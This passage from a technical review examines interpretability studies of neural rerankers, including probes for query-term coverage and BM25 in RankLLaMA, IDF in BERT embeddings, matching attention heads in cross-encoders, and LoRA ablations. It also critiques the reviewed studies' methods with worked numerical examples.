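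The two patterns are hard to compare because the features, the probes and the models all differ. One could fit coverage probes to BERT and BM25-bin probes to RankLLaMA, but neither group did.

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) probed for relevance itself in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*. They asked six instruction-tuned LLMs with 4 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether a passage was relevant. They trained linear probes to predict the human labels from the vector of the last prompt token, just before the model writes its answer. They put all of a query's passages in the same split.

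Relevance was hard to decode in the early layers and easiest in the middle-to-late ones. This is compatible with coverage rising through RankLLaMA, if rankers judge relevance partly from matches. With any grade above zero counted as relevant, the probes agreed with the assessors on the 2020 TREC queries with a Cohen's kappa between 0.33 and 0.38 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). These scores are much lower than those for coverage. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since relevance is a human opinion, while coverage is an exact function of the text.

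For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe agreed with the assessors better than the model's own written answers (0.35 against 0.19), while for Qwen2.5 7B the written answers did slightly better (0.38 against 0.35). Neither model was specially trained as a reranker, so a general-purpose LLM already has at least part of what a reranker needs.

### Similarity scores that probes partly recover

Chowdhury and colleagues also probed RankLlama2-7b for five statistical measures of similarity or distance between query and passage. The Euclidean score was the easiest to predict, with an $R^2$ that reached 0.6 but dipped before the final layer. The cosine between TF*IDF vectors was the hardest, even though search engines have used it for decades.

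Euclidean distance may have done better for reasons unrelated to matching. For a query vector $q$ and a passage vector $d$,

$$\lVert q-d\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot d$$

If these are vectors of word statistics, a 56-word passage (the MS MARCO average, according to Fan and colleagues) has a much larger $\lVert d\rVert^2$ than a six-word query. The distance then depends mainly on the passage, and only the last term measures the match. The cosine divides out both vectors' lengths, so it measures only the match.

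The remaining two probes predicted the cosine similarity between query and passage embeddings from two language models, one probe for BERT and one for T5. The $R^2$ for these scores reached 0.7 in RankLlama2-7b and 0.82 in RankLlama2-13b, the latter just short of the threshold for a strong feature.

Chowdhury and colleagues infer that RankLLaMA probably does not contain a copy of BERT or T5. They are surely right, but even a perfect $R^2$ would not have shown that it contains one, because different computations can produce the same score. The BERT and T5 curves track each other across the layers, which suggests that the probes detect what the two scores have in common, most likely how close the query and passage are in topic. If so, the 13-billion-parameter ranker encodes a good deal of semantic similarity alongside word overlap.

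### Sums, products and powers

RankLLaMA might encode the four features separately or merge them into a single quantity. To look for merged features, Chowdhury and colleagues probed the last layer for sums and products of the coverage ratio, mean TF/L and the variance of TF*IDF. All the combinations scored high on average. The sum of the three, its square and its cube also correlated strongly with the activations of both RankLLaMA models. They suggest that the network may have learned some representation of

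$$(\text{coverage ratio} + \text{mean TF/L} + \text{variance of TF*IDF})^k$$

A linear probe that predicts the sum of two features adds no information beyond the probes for each feature. If $w_1^\top h$ predicts one feature and $w_2^\top h$ another, then $(w_1+w_2)^\top h$ predicts their sum, whether or not the network ever adds them.

A probe can predict a sum of features well even when it cannot predict one of them. In the heron example, the sum is $0.67 + 0.1 + 18.67 = 19.44$, and the variance of TF*IDF makes up 96% of it. Chowdhury and colleagues do not mention putting the features on a common scale before adding them. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.3, and a probe predicts the first with an $R^2$ of 0.86 and the second not at all, the $R^2$ for their sum is still 0.86.

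A linear probe cannot multiply, but it can still approximate a product or power that the network has not computed, because a straight line fits a curve quite well over a limited range. Decoding a product is therefore not enough to show that the network has a merged feature. Suppose that a network perfectly encodes a feature $x$ and nothing else, with values of $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best linear probe then reaches the following scores.

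| Target | $R^2$ from $x$ alone |
| --- | --- |
| $x$ | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 0.94 |
| $x^3$ | 0.84 |

The same is true of products. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a linear probe given only $x$ and $y$ predicts $xy$ with an $R^2$ of 0.86, just above the threshold for a strong feature.

A better test would compare the probe with a regression that receives only the true values of the parts. If the activations predicted the product clearly better than this regression did, the network would have to contain some information about the interaction. Without this comparison, the high scores for combinations don't show that it does, because separately encoded features would also produce them.

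### Checking the neurons with Shapley values

The Shapley values that Chowdhury and colleagues used to check the selected neurons come from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the result that a set $S$ of contributors achieves together. The Shapley value of contributor $i$ among $n$ contributors is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The value of contributor $i$ is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. If neuron A alone raises NDCG by 0.1, neuron B alone by 0.2 and both together by 0.5, then A adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. A's value is the average of these, 0.2, and B's is 0.3.

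With 4,096 neurons there are $2^{4096}$ sets, far too many to try. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore approximated the values with integrated gradients. This method moves the activations in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often all zeros, to their actual values $x$, and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each neuron along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

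For $F = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero and actual values of 2 and 3, each neuron receives 3, for a total equal to the full output of 6.

The method needs an output that changes smoothly, but NDCG changes only when two passages swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Chowdhury and colleagues say they based the values on changes in NDCG, but do not explain how they handled the zero gradients.

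The selected neurons ranked within the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 query-passage pairs for the 7B model and in 84 for the 13B model. If that means the top 5%, randomly chosen groups of neurons would rank that high in about 5 of 100 pairs.

The sample has only 100 pairs, but the uncertainty is small compared with that difference. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 70% to 86% for the 7B model and 76% to 90% for the 13B model. These intervals overlap widely, so the sample does not show that the check works better for the larger model.

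The choice of comparison group matters more than the sample size. Integrated gradients multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, so neurons with large activations tend to receive large values. A probe with a penalty on its weights also tends to select neurons whose activations vary widely, because they need only small weights. The selected neurons could rank high partly for these reasons. A comparison with random neurons that have similarly large activations could rule this out, but Chowdhury and colleagues do not report one. Even then, showing that the ranking depends on coverage would require removing coverage and checking whether the ranking changes.

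### Removing a decodable feature

In *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024) carried out such a removal on TCT-ColBERT, a dual encoder that, despite its name, produces one vector per text. They tested six properties: BM25, term importance, semantic similarity, named entities, coreference and question type.

For numerical properties, they removed one direction from each vector, as in amnesic probing, but computed it as $w = X^\top y$ instead of using a probe's weights. Each row of $X$ is the vector for one query-passage pair, and $y$ holds the labels. If the data are centred, $w$ is the direction in which the vectors vary together with the label. Removing it leaves no dimension correlated with the label in the data used to compute $w$, so a linear regression on those data can do no better than predict the mean label.

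Removing BM25, term importance, named entities or question type made retrieval worse, but removing semantic similarity or coreference had no substantial effect. Removal did more damage in layers 8 to 11 than in the last layer.

Surprisingly, the cross-encoders of 2023 encoded named entities no better than the original BERT. A ranker can evidently use information inherited from pretraining, so comparing it with the base model shows only what fine-tuning added, which may be less than what the ranker uses. The semantic similarity result is harder to interpret because the measure came from older word vectors, and TCT-ColBERT may represent meaning differently.

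Nobody has published a comparable removal test for coverage in RankLLaMA. Caraeni and Fatima instead probe for additional features, including phrase matching, the order and proximity of query terms, and TF saturation. None of Chowdhury and colleagues' 19 features depends on word order, so these probes could show whether RankLLaMA encodes more about a match than which words occur and how often. The published abstract describes the features but gives no $R^2$ values.

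## Features that probes do not find

The probes that found coverage in RankLLaMA failed on more features than they found. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the missing features, in their current form, are not important to the ranker. But some of these failures look more like results of how researchers computed the labels, averaged the activations or fitted the regression.

### The missing features

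Chowdhury and colleagues report that ten classical features are missing from RankLlama2-7b but name only eight: the sum and maximum of TF, of TF/L and of TF*IDF, the variance of TF, and stream length. The ninth is probably BM25, which they call missing in their list of contributions but not in their results. The tenth may be the mean of TF, which they could not find in the 7B model in a later experiment.

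| Over the query terms | TF | TF/L | TF*IDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | missing | missing | missing |
| Minimum | found | found | found |
| Maximum | missing | missing | missing |
| Mean | probably missing | found | not stated |
| Variance | missing | not stated | found |

Including the two coverage features, seven features passed the threshold of 0.85. Four of them become easier to decode towards the last layer. The other three are the minima, which score 1.0 in all four rankers.

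The perfect scores for the minimum of TF are suspicious. This minimum is above zero only when a passage contains every query term, so predicting it perfectly requires identifying exactly which passages contain them all, yet the coverage probes score slightly below 1. More likely, all the test labels were identical, in which case the scikit-learn score function gives 1.0 to any probe that always predicts that one value.

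The statistical similarity scores did poorly too. Apart from the Euclidean score, which reached 0.6, Chowdhury and colleagues tested the TF*IDF cosine, the Manhattan distance and two divergences, Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon. The divergences compare each word's share of the query with its share of the passage. Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite when one text lacks a word that the other contains, so its values depend heavily on how the researcher smooths the zeros. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each text with the average of the two.

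### Different thresholds for presence and absence

A feature counts as present if its score reaches 0.85 in any of the 32 layers, but as absent if its score is below 0.1 in the last layer. A feature that scored 0.9 in layer 16 and 0.05 in layer 32 would therefore count as both present and absent. One that scored 0.5 in every layer would count as neither, even though its probe had clearly detected some signal.

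A ranker may use information in earlier layers and then discard it, so probing only the last layer can understate what the ranker encodes. In the BERT rankers that Wallat and colleagues probed, BM25 was easiest to decode in layers 5 and 6 and much harder to decode in layer 12.

The maximum and variance of TF may be cases of this in the LLM rerankers. Chowdhury and colleagues list both as missing from RankLlama2-7b. But in their chart of best-layer scores, both are among the features that differ most across the four rankers, so at least one ranker must encode them to some degree in some layer.

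The probes did not find stream length or the sum of TF in the 7B model, but they found both in the last layer of the 13B model on MS MARCO data. This fits poorly with the conclusion that all four rankers encode the features in largely the same way.

Probes most consistently fail to find the sum of TF/L. Their scores for it are near zero even in the best layer of each of the four rankers, and below zero in the last layer of RankLlama2-7b.

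### Scores below zero

Many of the missing features had a highly negative R², which is weaker evidence of absence than a score of zero. A probe that scores far below zero has probably fitted noise in the training pairs, and one with a better-chosen penalty would have scored higher, perhaps much higher.

Chowdhury and colleagues do not discuss this or the other explanations that follow, which are inferences from the design of their probes.

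If the probes used Lasso, the fixed penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ could have caused the overfitting, because it has little effect on a probe whose label takes large values. If the standard deviation of stream length is 25 words, the penalty is equivalent to 0.004 on a standardised label, which is very weak for a regression with 4,096 weights and several thousand training pairs.

Overfitting would then be worst for labels with large values, such as stream length, BM25 and the sum and maximum of TF*IDF, none of which the probes found. However, they did find the variance of TF*IDF, which also takes large values. The explanation also does not apply if the probes used ridge regression.

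### The sum and the mean of TF/L

The oddest result concerns two features that are almost the same. For a query with $m$ terms,

$$\text{sum of TF/L} = m \times \text{mean of TF/L}$$

The probes decoded the mean with an R² above 0.85, but their R² for the sum was near zero. Chowdhury and colleagues write that the LLM "highly seeks" the mean and does not seek the sum.

A ranker cannot prefer one of these two features to the other, because it only compares passages for the same query. For a single query, $m$ is constant, so both features put the passages in the same order and unpenalised linear probes would predict them equally well. The gap must come from differences between queries, from the labels or from the fitting.

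The regularization penalty is unlikely to be the cause. The sum normally varies more than the mean, so a fixed Lasso penalty restricts the probe for the sum less. With ridge, the scale of the labels does not affect how much the penalty restricts the probe.

Differences in query length could produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that there are two queries, one with three terms and one with nine, and two passages for each:

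| Terms in the query | Sum of TF/L | Mean of TF/L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.016 |

A probe that has access only to query length would predict a mean of 0.040 for the short query and 0.013 for the long one, for an R² of 0.88. For the sum, its best prediction would always be 0.12, for an R² of 0. The high R² for the mean is misleading here, because the probe has learned nothing about matching. Real passages probably vary more in how much of their text matches the query, so query length would explain less of the variation in the mean than it does in this example.

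The labels may also measure something other than the named features. Microsoft lists these features without formulas, and someone computing them for new data could easily include every word in the passage instead of only the query's terms. The sum of TF/L would then be exactly 1 for every passage, because the shares of all the words add up to the whole text, so a probe would have no variation to predict. The mean of TF/L would be 1 divided by the number of distinct words, or 1/9 for the heron passage.

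With labels of this kind, the sum of TF would equal stream length. The results are consistent with this, since both features are missing from the 7B model and present in the 13B model. This is a conjecture, but anyone with the code that generated the labels could check it in minutes.

### Averaging over tokens

Averaging the token vectors makes features that are already divided by length easier for a linear probe to decode, because the probe cannot turn a rate, such as matches per token, back into a total. The sum of TF should therefore be harder to decode than the sum of TF/L.

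The average of a sentence's word vectors retains some information about the sentence's length. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, averaged the word vectors of Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to predict which of eight length ranges each sentence fell into. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the classifier was not mainly relying on words typical of long sentences.

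Adi and colleagues trace the result to the length of the averaged vector, its norm. When vectors point in different directions, they partly cancel out, and the more of them there are, the shorter their average. If the word vectors are independent and centred on zero, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $k$ dimensions, the average $\bar{h}$ of $L$ vectors satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{h} \rVert^2 = \frac{k\sigma^2}{L}$$

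A linear probe cannot compute a squared norm. The signal also fades in longer texts. By this formula, the norm falls by about 29% when a text grows from 5 to 10 words but by only 5% when it grows from 50 to 55, and MS MARCO passages average 56 words.

RankLLaMA's averages should also contain length in a form that a linear probe can recover. The first token is the same in every input and cannot attend to later ones, so its vector $v$ at a given layer is always the same. It contributes $v/L$ to the average of $L$ tokens. If lengths were spread evenly between 30 and 100 tokens, a linear function of $1/L$ would predict $L$ with an R² of 0.91. A real probe would do worse because the other tokens add noise. Still, averaging alone is a poor explanation for why the probes did not find stream length, especially as probes on the 13B model found it with the same averaging.

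Averaging the vectors is also a poor explanation for totals that score near zero. If match rate and passage length were independent, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, a linear probe that could recover both would predict their product, the number of matches, with an R² of 0.89. A probe that could recover only the match rate would still reach 0.44. Probes on the same averaged vectors also predicted the number of covered terms, which is a count rather than a rate, with an R² of at least 0.95.

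### Labels for BM25

The BM25 labels can be lower for passages that contain the query's words than for passages that don't, because Chowdhury and colleagues computed IDF from each query's retrieved passages, where those words are common. If "heron" occurs in 90 of 100 retrieved passages and "nest" in 50, the standard formula gives them IDFs of −2.15 and 0. The heron passage from the worked example would then score −2.96 instead of 8.875, while a passage with none of the query words would score 0.

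If another query's terms each occur in fewer than half of its retrieved passages, more matches would raise the label as usual. More matches can therefore raise the label for one query and lower it for another, and a single set of probe weights cannot fit both.

How much this matters depends on how the code handles negative IDFs. Chowdhury and colleagues describe their BM25 only as the well-known Okapi implementation. A common Python class named BM25Okapi, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, replaces negative IDFs with a quarter of the average IDF. According to Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*, the documentation for BM25 in a widely used search library, Lucene adds 1 inside the logarithm, which keeps the IDF above zero. The three versions give a term these weights:

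| Passages with the term, out of 100 | No correction | BM25Okapi, if the average IDF is 3.6 | Lucene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.26 |
| 45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90 | −2.15 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

With the BM25Okapi correction, a term in 90 passages counts more than four times as much as a term in 45, although IDF is meant to give rarer terms more weight. A ranker could encode an exact BM25 score based on word frequencies on the web and still match none of these labels well.

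Negative IDFs would explain why the probes found the variance of TF*IDF but not its sum or maximum. Reversing the sign of every IDF in the heron example changes the three TF*IDF values from 10, 0 and 2 to −10, 0 and −2. The sum changes from 12 to −12 and the maximum from 10 to 0, but the variance stays at 18.67. But the perfect scores for the minimum of TF*IDF suggest that there were no negative IDFs, because they would have made the minimum vary from passage to passage. Either way, IDF cannot explain why the probes missed the TF and TF/L features or stream length, because none of these uses it.

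Another difficulty is that BM25 selected the passages, so those with low BM25 scores are mostly absent. That lowers R², which depends on how widely the labels vary. With the same typical error of 2 points, a probe has an R² of 0.89 if the standard deviation of the BM25 scores is 6, but only 0.17 if it is 2.2.

The narrow range of BM25 scores probably had a modest effect here. Chowdhury and colleagues balanced high and low values, although they could not include low-scoring passages that BM25 had never retrieved. They also pooled 500 queries, and BM25 scores differ a lot between queries because longer queries have more terms to add up. The narrow range would matter more in a test within single queries.

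The failure with RankLLaMA contrasts with the success of Wallat and colleagues, who decoded BM25 from BERT rankers. Their experiment differs in almost every respect:

| | BERT rankers | RankLLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | one of ten bins | the score itself |
| Combining the tokens | learned attention | plain average |
| Probe | one hidden layer | linear |
| Training pairs | 40,000 | several thousand |
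| BM25 | decodable | reported missing |

Any of these differences could have caused the contrasting results, so the contrast is not evidence that BERT rankers encode BM25 and LLM rerankers do not.

### What the ranker may encode instead

Chowdhury and colleagues are right to limit their claim to the features "in their current form", because nothing in a ranker's training requires it to compute the BM25 score as a single number. In *Pathway to Relevance*, the conference version of their study of a small cross-encoder, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) find signals for term frequency and term rarity in separate components. The model combines these signals only in its later layers. A probe for the finished score could miss this kind of computation.

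A linear probe can also miss a number that the network stores exactly. Suppose a network represents a value as an angle $\theta$ between 0 and $2\pi$, using one dimension for $\cos\theta$ and another for $\sin\theta$. The two dimensions determine the angle, but if the angles are evenly spread over that range, the best linear probe predicts them with an R² of only 0.61.

However, the same averaged vectors and type of probe gave 0.95 or more for coverage, so the ranker probably holds coverage in a far more accessible form than features such as the total number of matches. That would make sense for ranking. A passage that mentions a heron, a bird and a nest once each is more likely to answer a query with those three words than a passage that repeats "heron" five times, even though the second has more matches.

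### Telling absence from a failed readout

A few experiments could distinguish between the explanations. In the easiest, which requires no activations, researchers would train the probe to predict the BM25 label from the true values of TF, IDF and passage length for each query term. If a linear regression fails even with these inputs, its failure on RankLLaMA's activations is only weak evidence that the model does not encode BM25.

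Researchers could also test the probe by adding a small multiple of the standardised label to one dimension of the averaged vectors and refitting it. If the probe cannot recover this added signal, the problem is the penalty or the number of training pairs. Repeating the test with weaker and weaker signals would show how faint a feature the probe can detect.

The labels need IDFs from the full MS MARCO collection of about 8.8 million passages, and the penalty needs tuning on validation data for each feature. Caraeni and Fatima include BM25, stream length and both divergences among their ridge probes of RankLLaMA 7B, so their R² values, if published, would show whether probes still miss these features without Lasso. Computing scores within single queries would be a further check. The sum and the mean of TF/L should then have the same score, and if they don't, there is a mistake in the labels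 or the fitting.

Researchers could test the effect of averaging by summing the token vectors instead. If each matching token's vector carries a mark of the match, the total number of matches would be a linear function of the sum. The sum also depends on the number of tokens, so the same probe would have to do clearly better on RankLLaMA than on an untrained network to show that it detects more than input length. A separate probe on the end-of-sequence token would cover the one vector from which the ranker computes its score.

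A small nonlinear probe with learned attention, like the one for BERT, could test for BM25 in every layer. If it recovers planted signals but not a BM25 score, and TF and IDF can be decoded separately, the ranker most likely keeps the two apart and never computes BM25 as a single number.

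## Evidence from attention patterns and embedding weights

A ranker cannot compute a word's rarity from one query and one passage, so any IDF information has to be in its weights. The embedding matrix is the natural place to look for it because it gives a token the same starting vector in every text.

### Term rarity in BERT's embeddings

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, computed the IDF of BERT's tokens over 3.2 million MS MARCO documents. They ran queries through BERT without any documents and trained a linear probe to predict each token's IDF from its vector. They scored the probe by the Pearson correlation between predicted and true IDFs within each query, so it could not score higher by recognising the query, as may have happened with the R² values for RankLLaMA.

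The probe reached a correlation of 0.97 on BERT's starting vectors. Probes on GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that also give each word one fixed vector, reached 0.95 and 0.78. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because a probe on random vectors reached only 0.04 and the probe has 768 weights for a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens.

The IDF information in BERT's embedding matrix probably comes from pretraining. BERT learns to predict hidden words, and good predictions depend partly on how common each word is. BERT also uses the embedding matrix to score candidate words, so word frequencies can shape the matrix directly.

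IDF is harder to decode from higher layers of the network. Choi and colleagues compared the original BERT with two versions of the late-interaction ranker ColBERT, one trained by ordinary fine-tuning and the other by prefix-tuning, which trains a small set of extra vectors that each layer can attend to.

| Correlation with IDF | Original BERT | Fine-tuned ColBERT | Prefix-tuned ColBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
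| Layer 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Layer 6 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Layer 12 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Choi and colleagues liken the decline to the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. But the theorem does not cover linear probes, because later layers can make a feature easier for a probe to read, as they seem to do for coverage in RankLLaMA. The decline more likely occurs because each layer mixes information about neighbouring words into a token's vector.

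Both rankers keep more IDF information in their upper layers than the original BERT does, and the prefix-tuned one, which ranks better, keeps the most. This is consistent with IDF helping ranking, but ranking did not improve when Choi and colleagues tried to make IDF easier to decode in the upper layers during fine-tuning. They suggest that BERT may already have all the IDF information it needs.

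They also compared IDF with the attention from [CLS] to each query token in the last layer. In the original BERT, ten of the twelve heads gave more weight to common tokens, and no head's correlation with IDF exceeded 0.08. After fine-tuning, two heads had correlations of 0.44 and 0.51, and the highest in the prefix-tuned model was 0.53. Such a head averages the query's tokens with weights that resemble IDF. Eight heads in each ranker still gave more weight to common tokens, most of them more strongly than before. ColBERT computes its score from one vector per token, including [CLS], so the last layer's [CLS] attention affects only one of those vectors.

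Choi and colleagues say explicitly that none of this shows a ranker uses IDF. The best evidence on whether one does comes from Lu and colleagues, who found an IDF-like signal in the embedding matrix of a small cross-encoder and edited it to see how the scores changed.

### Attention on full stops and separators

*An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* (Zhan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) studied the attention of a 12-layer BERT cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. In every layer, the model put a lot of weight on tokens that occur in most documents, such as full stops. It also gave a large share of its attention to [CLS] and to the [SEP] tokens that mark the ends of the query and the passage, although these carried little information about relevance.

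The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token matches. The head outputs the weighted average of the vectors $W_V x_i$. If that vector is close to zero for a separator, the head adds very little even with a weight of 0.8 on the separator. A large attention weight on a token therefore doesn't mean that the head passes on much information from it.

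In the notes to their code, Zhan and colleagues report no significant difference between the attention distributions for relevant and irrelevant passages. Averaging over all heads could easily hide a few that respond to relevance, so it makes sense to examine the heads individually.

### Heads that match query and passage

Vast and colleagues did so for three cross-encoders: MiniLM, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. For each head, they took the largest attention weight that each query token gives to any passage token, and averaged over the $n$ query tokens:

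$$M_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; a(q_i, d_j)$$

Here $a(q_i,d_j)$ is the weight that query token $i$ gives to passage token $j$, and $r$ is the passage's relevance level. For the same query, they subtracted the value for a non-relevant passage from the value for a relevant one. If the difference is well above zero, the head focuses on something in relevant passages that is missing from non-relevant ones. They repeated the calculation for attention from passage tokens to query tokens.

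Their second measure is entropy, $-\sum_j a(q_i,d_j)\log a(q_i,d_j)$, which is low when the attention falls on few tokens. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four passage tokens give an entropy of 0.94, and four weights of 0.25 give 1.39. Entropy is also low when very little of a head's attention goes to the passage. Fifty weights of 0.001, with the rest of the attention elsewhere, give 0.35. Lower entropy therefore indicates a matching head only when the maximum is also higher. To separate exact matches from other matches, Vast and colleagues also measured how much of the attention between query and passage goes to identical tokens.

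All three models have heads that match in this sense. The clearest examples are below, written as layer/head and counted from zero.

| Model | Matches identical tokens | Matches different tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM (12 layers) | 4/9, 7/9 | 9/2 |
| MonoBERT-base (12 layers) | 3/0, 4/3 | 8/2, 9/9 |
| MonoBERT-large (24 layers) | 11/13, 15/13 | 15/9, 17/9 |

Exact matching tends to come first, in the early to middle layers, although layer 15 of MonoBERT-large has both exact-match heads and heads that match different tokens. Vast and colleagues call the latter semantic, which fits an early finding in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (Qiao, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) that BERT favors matches between paraphrases. But a match between different tokens isn't always a match in meaning alone, since "nest" and "nests" can also count as different tokens. Vast and colleagues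 acknowledge that they undercount word matches for this reason.

The differences are largest against non-relevant passages drawn at random, which seldom share words with the query. They shrink against hard negatives, which often do, and in MonoBERT-large the two exact-matching heads no longer stand out. One would expect this of heads that match words. The corresponding heads in the two smaller models are less affected, so they may respond to more than the word itself.

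The comparison includes only passages for which the model agreed with the human label of relevant or non-relevant. The patterns therefore describe the models' correct judgements and may differ where a model is wrong.

The weights give some support to the matching interpretation. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is proportional to $x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y$, where $x$ is the vector of the attending token and $y$ that of the other. Vast and colleagues used the singular vectors of $W_Q^\top W_K$ to compute a number equal to the matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal. For random vectors with independent components of variance one, the trace is the average score of a vector paired with an exact copy of itself, so a head with a large trace tends to favour tokens that resemble the attending token. The matching heads tend to have large traces and to favour attention between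 query and passage over attention within either text. Some matching heads do not meet these criteria, so the explanation is incomplete.

Stronger support comes from Vast and colleagues, who used a variant of integrated gradients to rank MiniLM's heads by their effect on the score. Eight of the top ten are among the matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found through interventions on the same kind of model.

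### From the passage to the query to [CLS]

A match affects the score only once information about it reaches [CLS]. To trace that information, Vast and colleagues divided the input into five parts: [CLS], the query, the first separator, the passage and the second separator. Each part can send information to itself or any other, so every head has 25 possible directions. They then trained a mask to switch off as many directions as possible without changing the model's scores. The masks kept about 9% of the directions in MiniLM, 15% in MonoBERT-base and 21% in MonoBERT-large, and NDCG did not fall significantly for any of the models.

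The remaining directions follow a rough sequence. In the early and middle layers, information moves within and between the query and passage. Later, most of it flows into the query tokens. In the last few layers, it moves to [CLS], from the query tokens in MiniLM and from both the query and the passage in the MonoBERT models.

Zhan and colleagues had also found that information from the passage collects in the query tokens. But they concluded that the passage tokens' vectors do not depend on the query, so a system could compute them in advance. Vast and colleagues disagree, because they found that the flow from query to passage is just as important in the early and middle layers. Their position is better supported because it rests on three models and on both the masks and the gradients.

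Vast and colleagues also blocked information flow in chosen directions from the first layer up to a given layer. When they blocked flow between passage tokens at every layer, the rankings got worse but stayed far better than random. The models can therefore do some matching without using the context of the passage's words, unless that context reaches them through the query tokens. When they blocked all flow within and between the query and passage, rankings on the TREC queries fell to chance.

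Blocking everything that flows into [CLS] did little harm until the block extended into the last few layers. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2021) had also found, in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, that [CLS] gathers relevance information only near the end. But when Vast and colleagues applied monoBERT-base's final scoring step to [CLS] at every layer, the result was close to the final prediction from about layer 3 onwards. Both findings can be true if [CLS] picks up relevance information early but can collect it again later, so that losing the early copy does little harm.

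### Signs of non-relevance in MiniLM

In MiniLM, heads 3/8 and 9/9 attend more between query and passage when the passage is not relevant, and they concentrate on tokens that differ from the attending token. They do this on both MS MARCO and other domains. MonoBERT-base has weaker versions of these heads, in one direction only, and MonoBERT-large seems to have none.

A blocking experiment supports the same conclusion. When Vast and colleagues blocked [CLS] from attending to any token but itself, MiniLM still kept about 80% of its ranking performance. Information about the passage could still reach [CLS] because they set the other weights to zero after the softmax, so the weight that [CLS] gives itself still depends on the rest of the input. If that weight is 0.9 for one passage and 0.4 for another, the difference alone carries information about the two passages.

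Vast and colleagues then set the attention weight from [CLS] to itself by hand, for one query and one unrelated passage. As this weight increased, MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose, with a correlation of 0.92. For MonoBERT-large the correlation was 0.14, and for MonoBERT-base the probability rose and fell. They infer that MiniLM predicts relevance by default and checks the passage for evidence of irrelevance.

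One query-passage pair is weak evidence, and switching off nearly all attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A MiniLM model trained on harder negatives predicted "relevant" regardless of the weight, which fits the idea of a default but also shows how much the default depends on the training data. The heads are more convincing evidence because they show the pattern in ordinary inputs. It is still unclear what they respond to, but it may be a query term missing from the passage, which would make the signal the reverse of query term coverage.

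### Attention and MLP updates in LLM rerankers

For LLM rerankers, the studies of attention ask which of the changes made by LoRA matter. Nijasure and colleagues, whose rank-1 rerankers already did well, found no consistent benefit from ranks 2, 8 and 32, and Mistral even did best with rank 1. They then took models trained with rank 8 and removed either the attention updates or the MLP updates, with these effects on NDCG (here on a 0-to-1 scale):

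| LoRA updates left in place | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| MLP only | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Attention only | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The attention updates contribute more in all three models. This is unsurprising, because ranking requires comparing two texts and only attention moves information between them.

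But a model can rank almost as well without the attention updates. When Nijasure and colleagues trained only the MLPs from the start, Llama 3.1 scored 0.75, which is 98% of its score when both attention and the MLPs were trained. The base model's attention evidently moves enough information for the MLPs to use, provided they are trained to work with it. Removing an update from a trained network therefore shows how much that network depends on it, but a network trained differently might not need it.

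In the Llama model with trained MLPs, the updates in layers 5 to 15 alone gave 0.67. In Mistral, the same layers gave 0.56, and including the later layers raised this to 0.68.

### Which attention updates RankLLaMA needs

In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) tested particular layers and heads of RankLLaMA 7B. They left the MLP updates in place throughout and varied only the attention updates. A "keep" ablation applies the attention updates in one part of the network and restores the base model's attention weights everywhere else. An "omit" ablation restores the base attention weights in that part only. They ran these ablations on single heads, single layers and windows of six consecutive layers.

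The test set has 50 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. NDCG was 0.199 for the base model and 0.911 for RankLLaMA. A random ranking would average 0.21, so the base model was ranking at chance.

Layers 10 to 18 mattered most. Keeping the attention updates in a window from this region raised NDCG by more than 0.4, over half the full gain of 0.712. Omitting layers 13 to 18 caused the largest drop of any window. Among single layers, 14 and 29 stood out. In a version of RankLLaMA trained on whole documents, the important layers were 7 to 16, and keeping them recovered over 70% of the gain.

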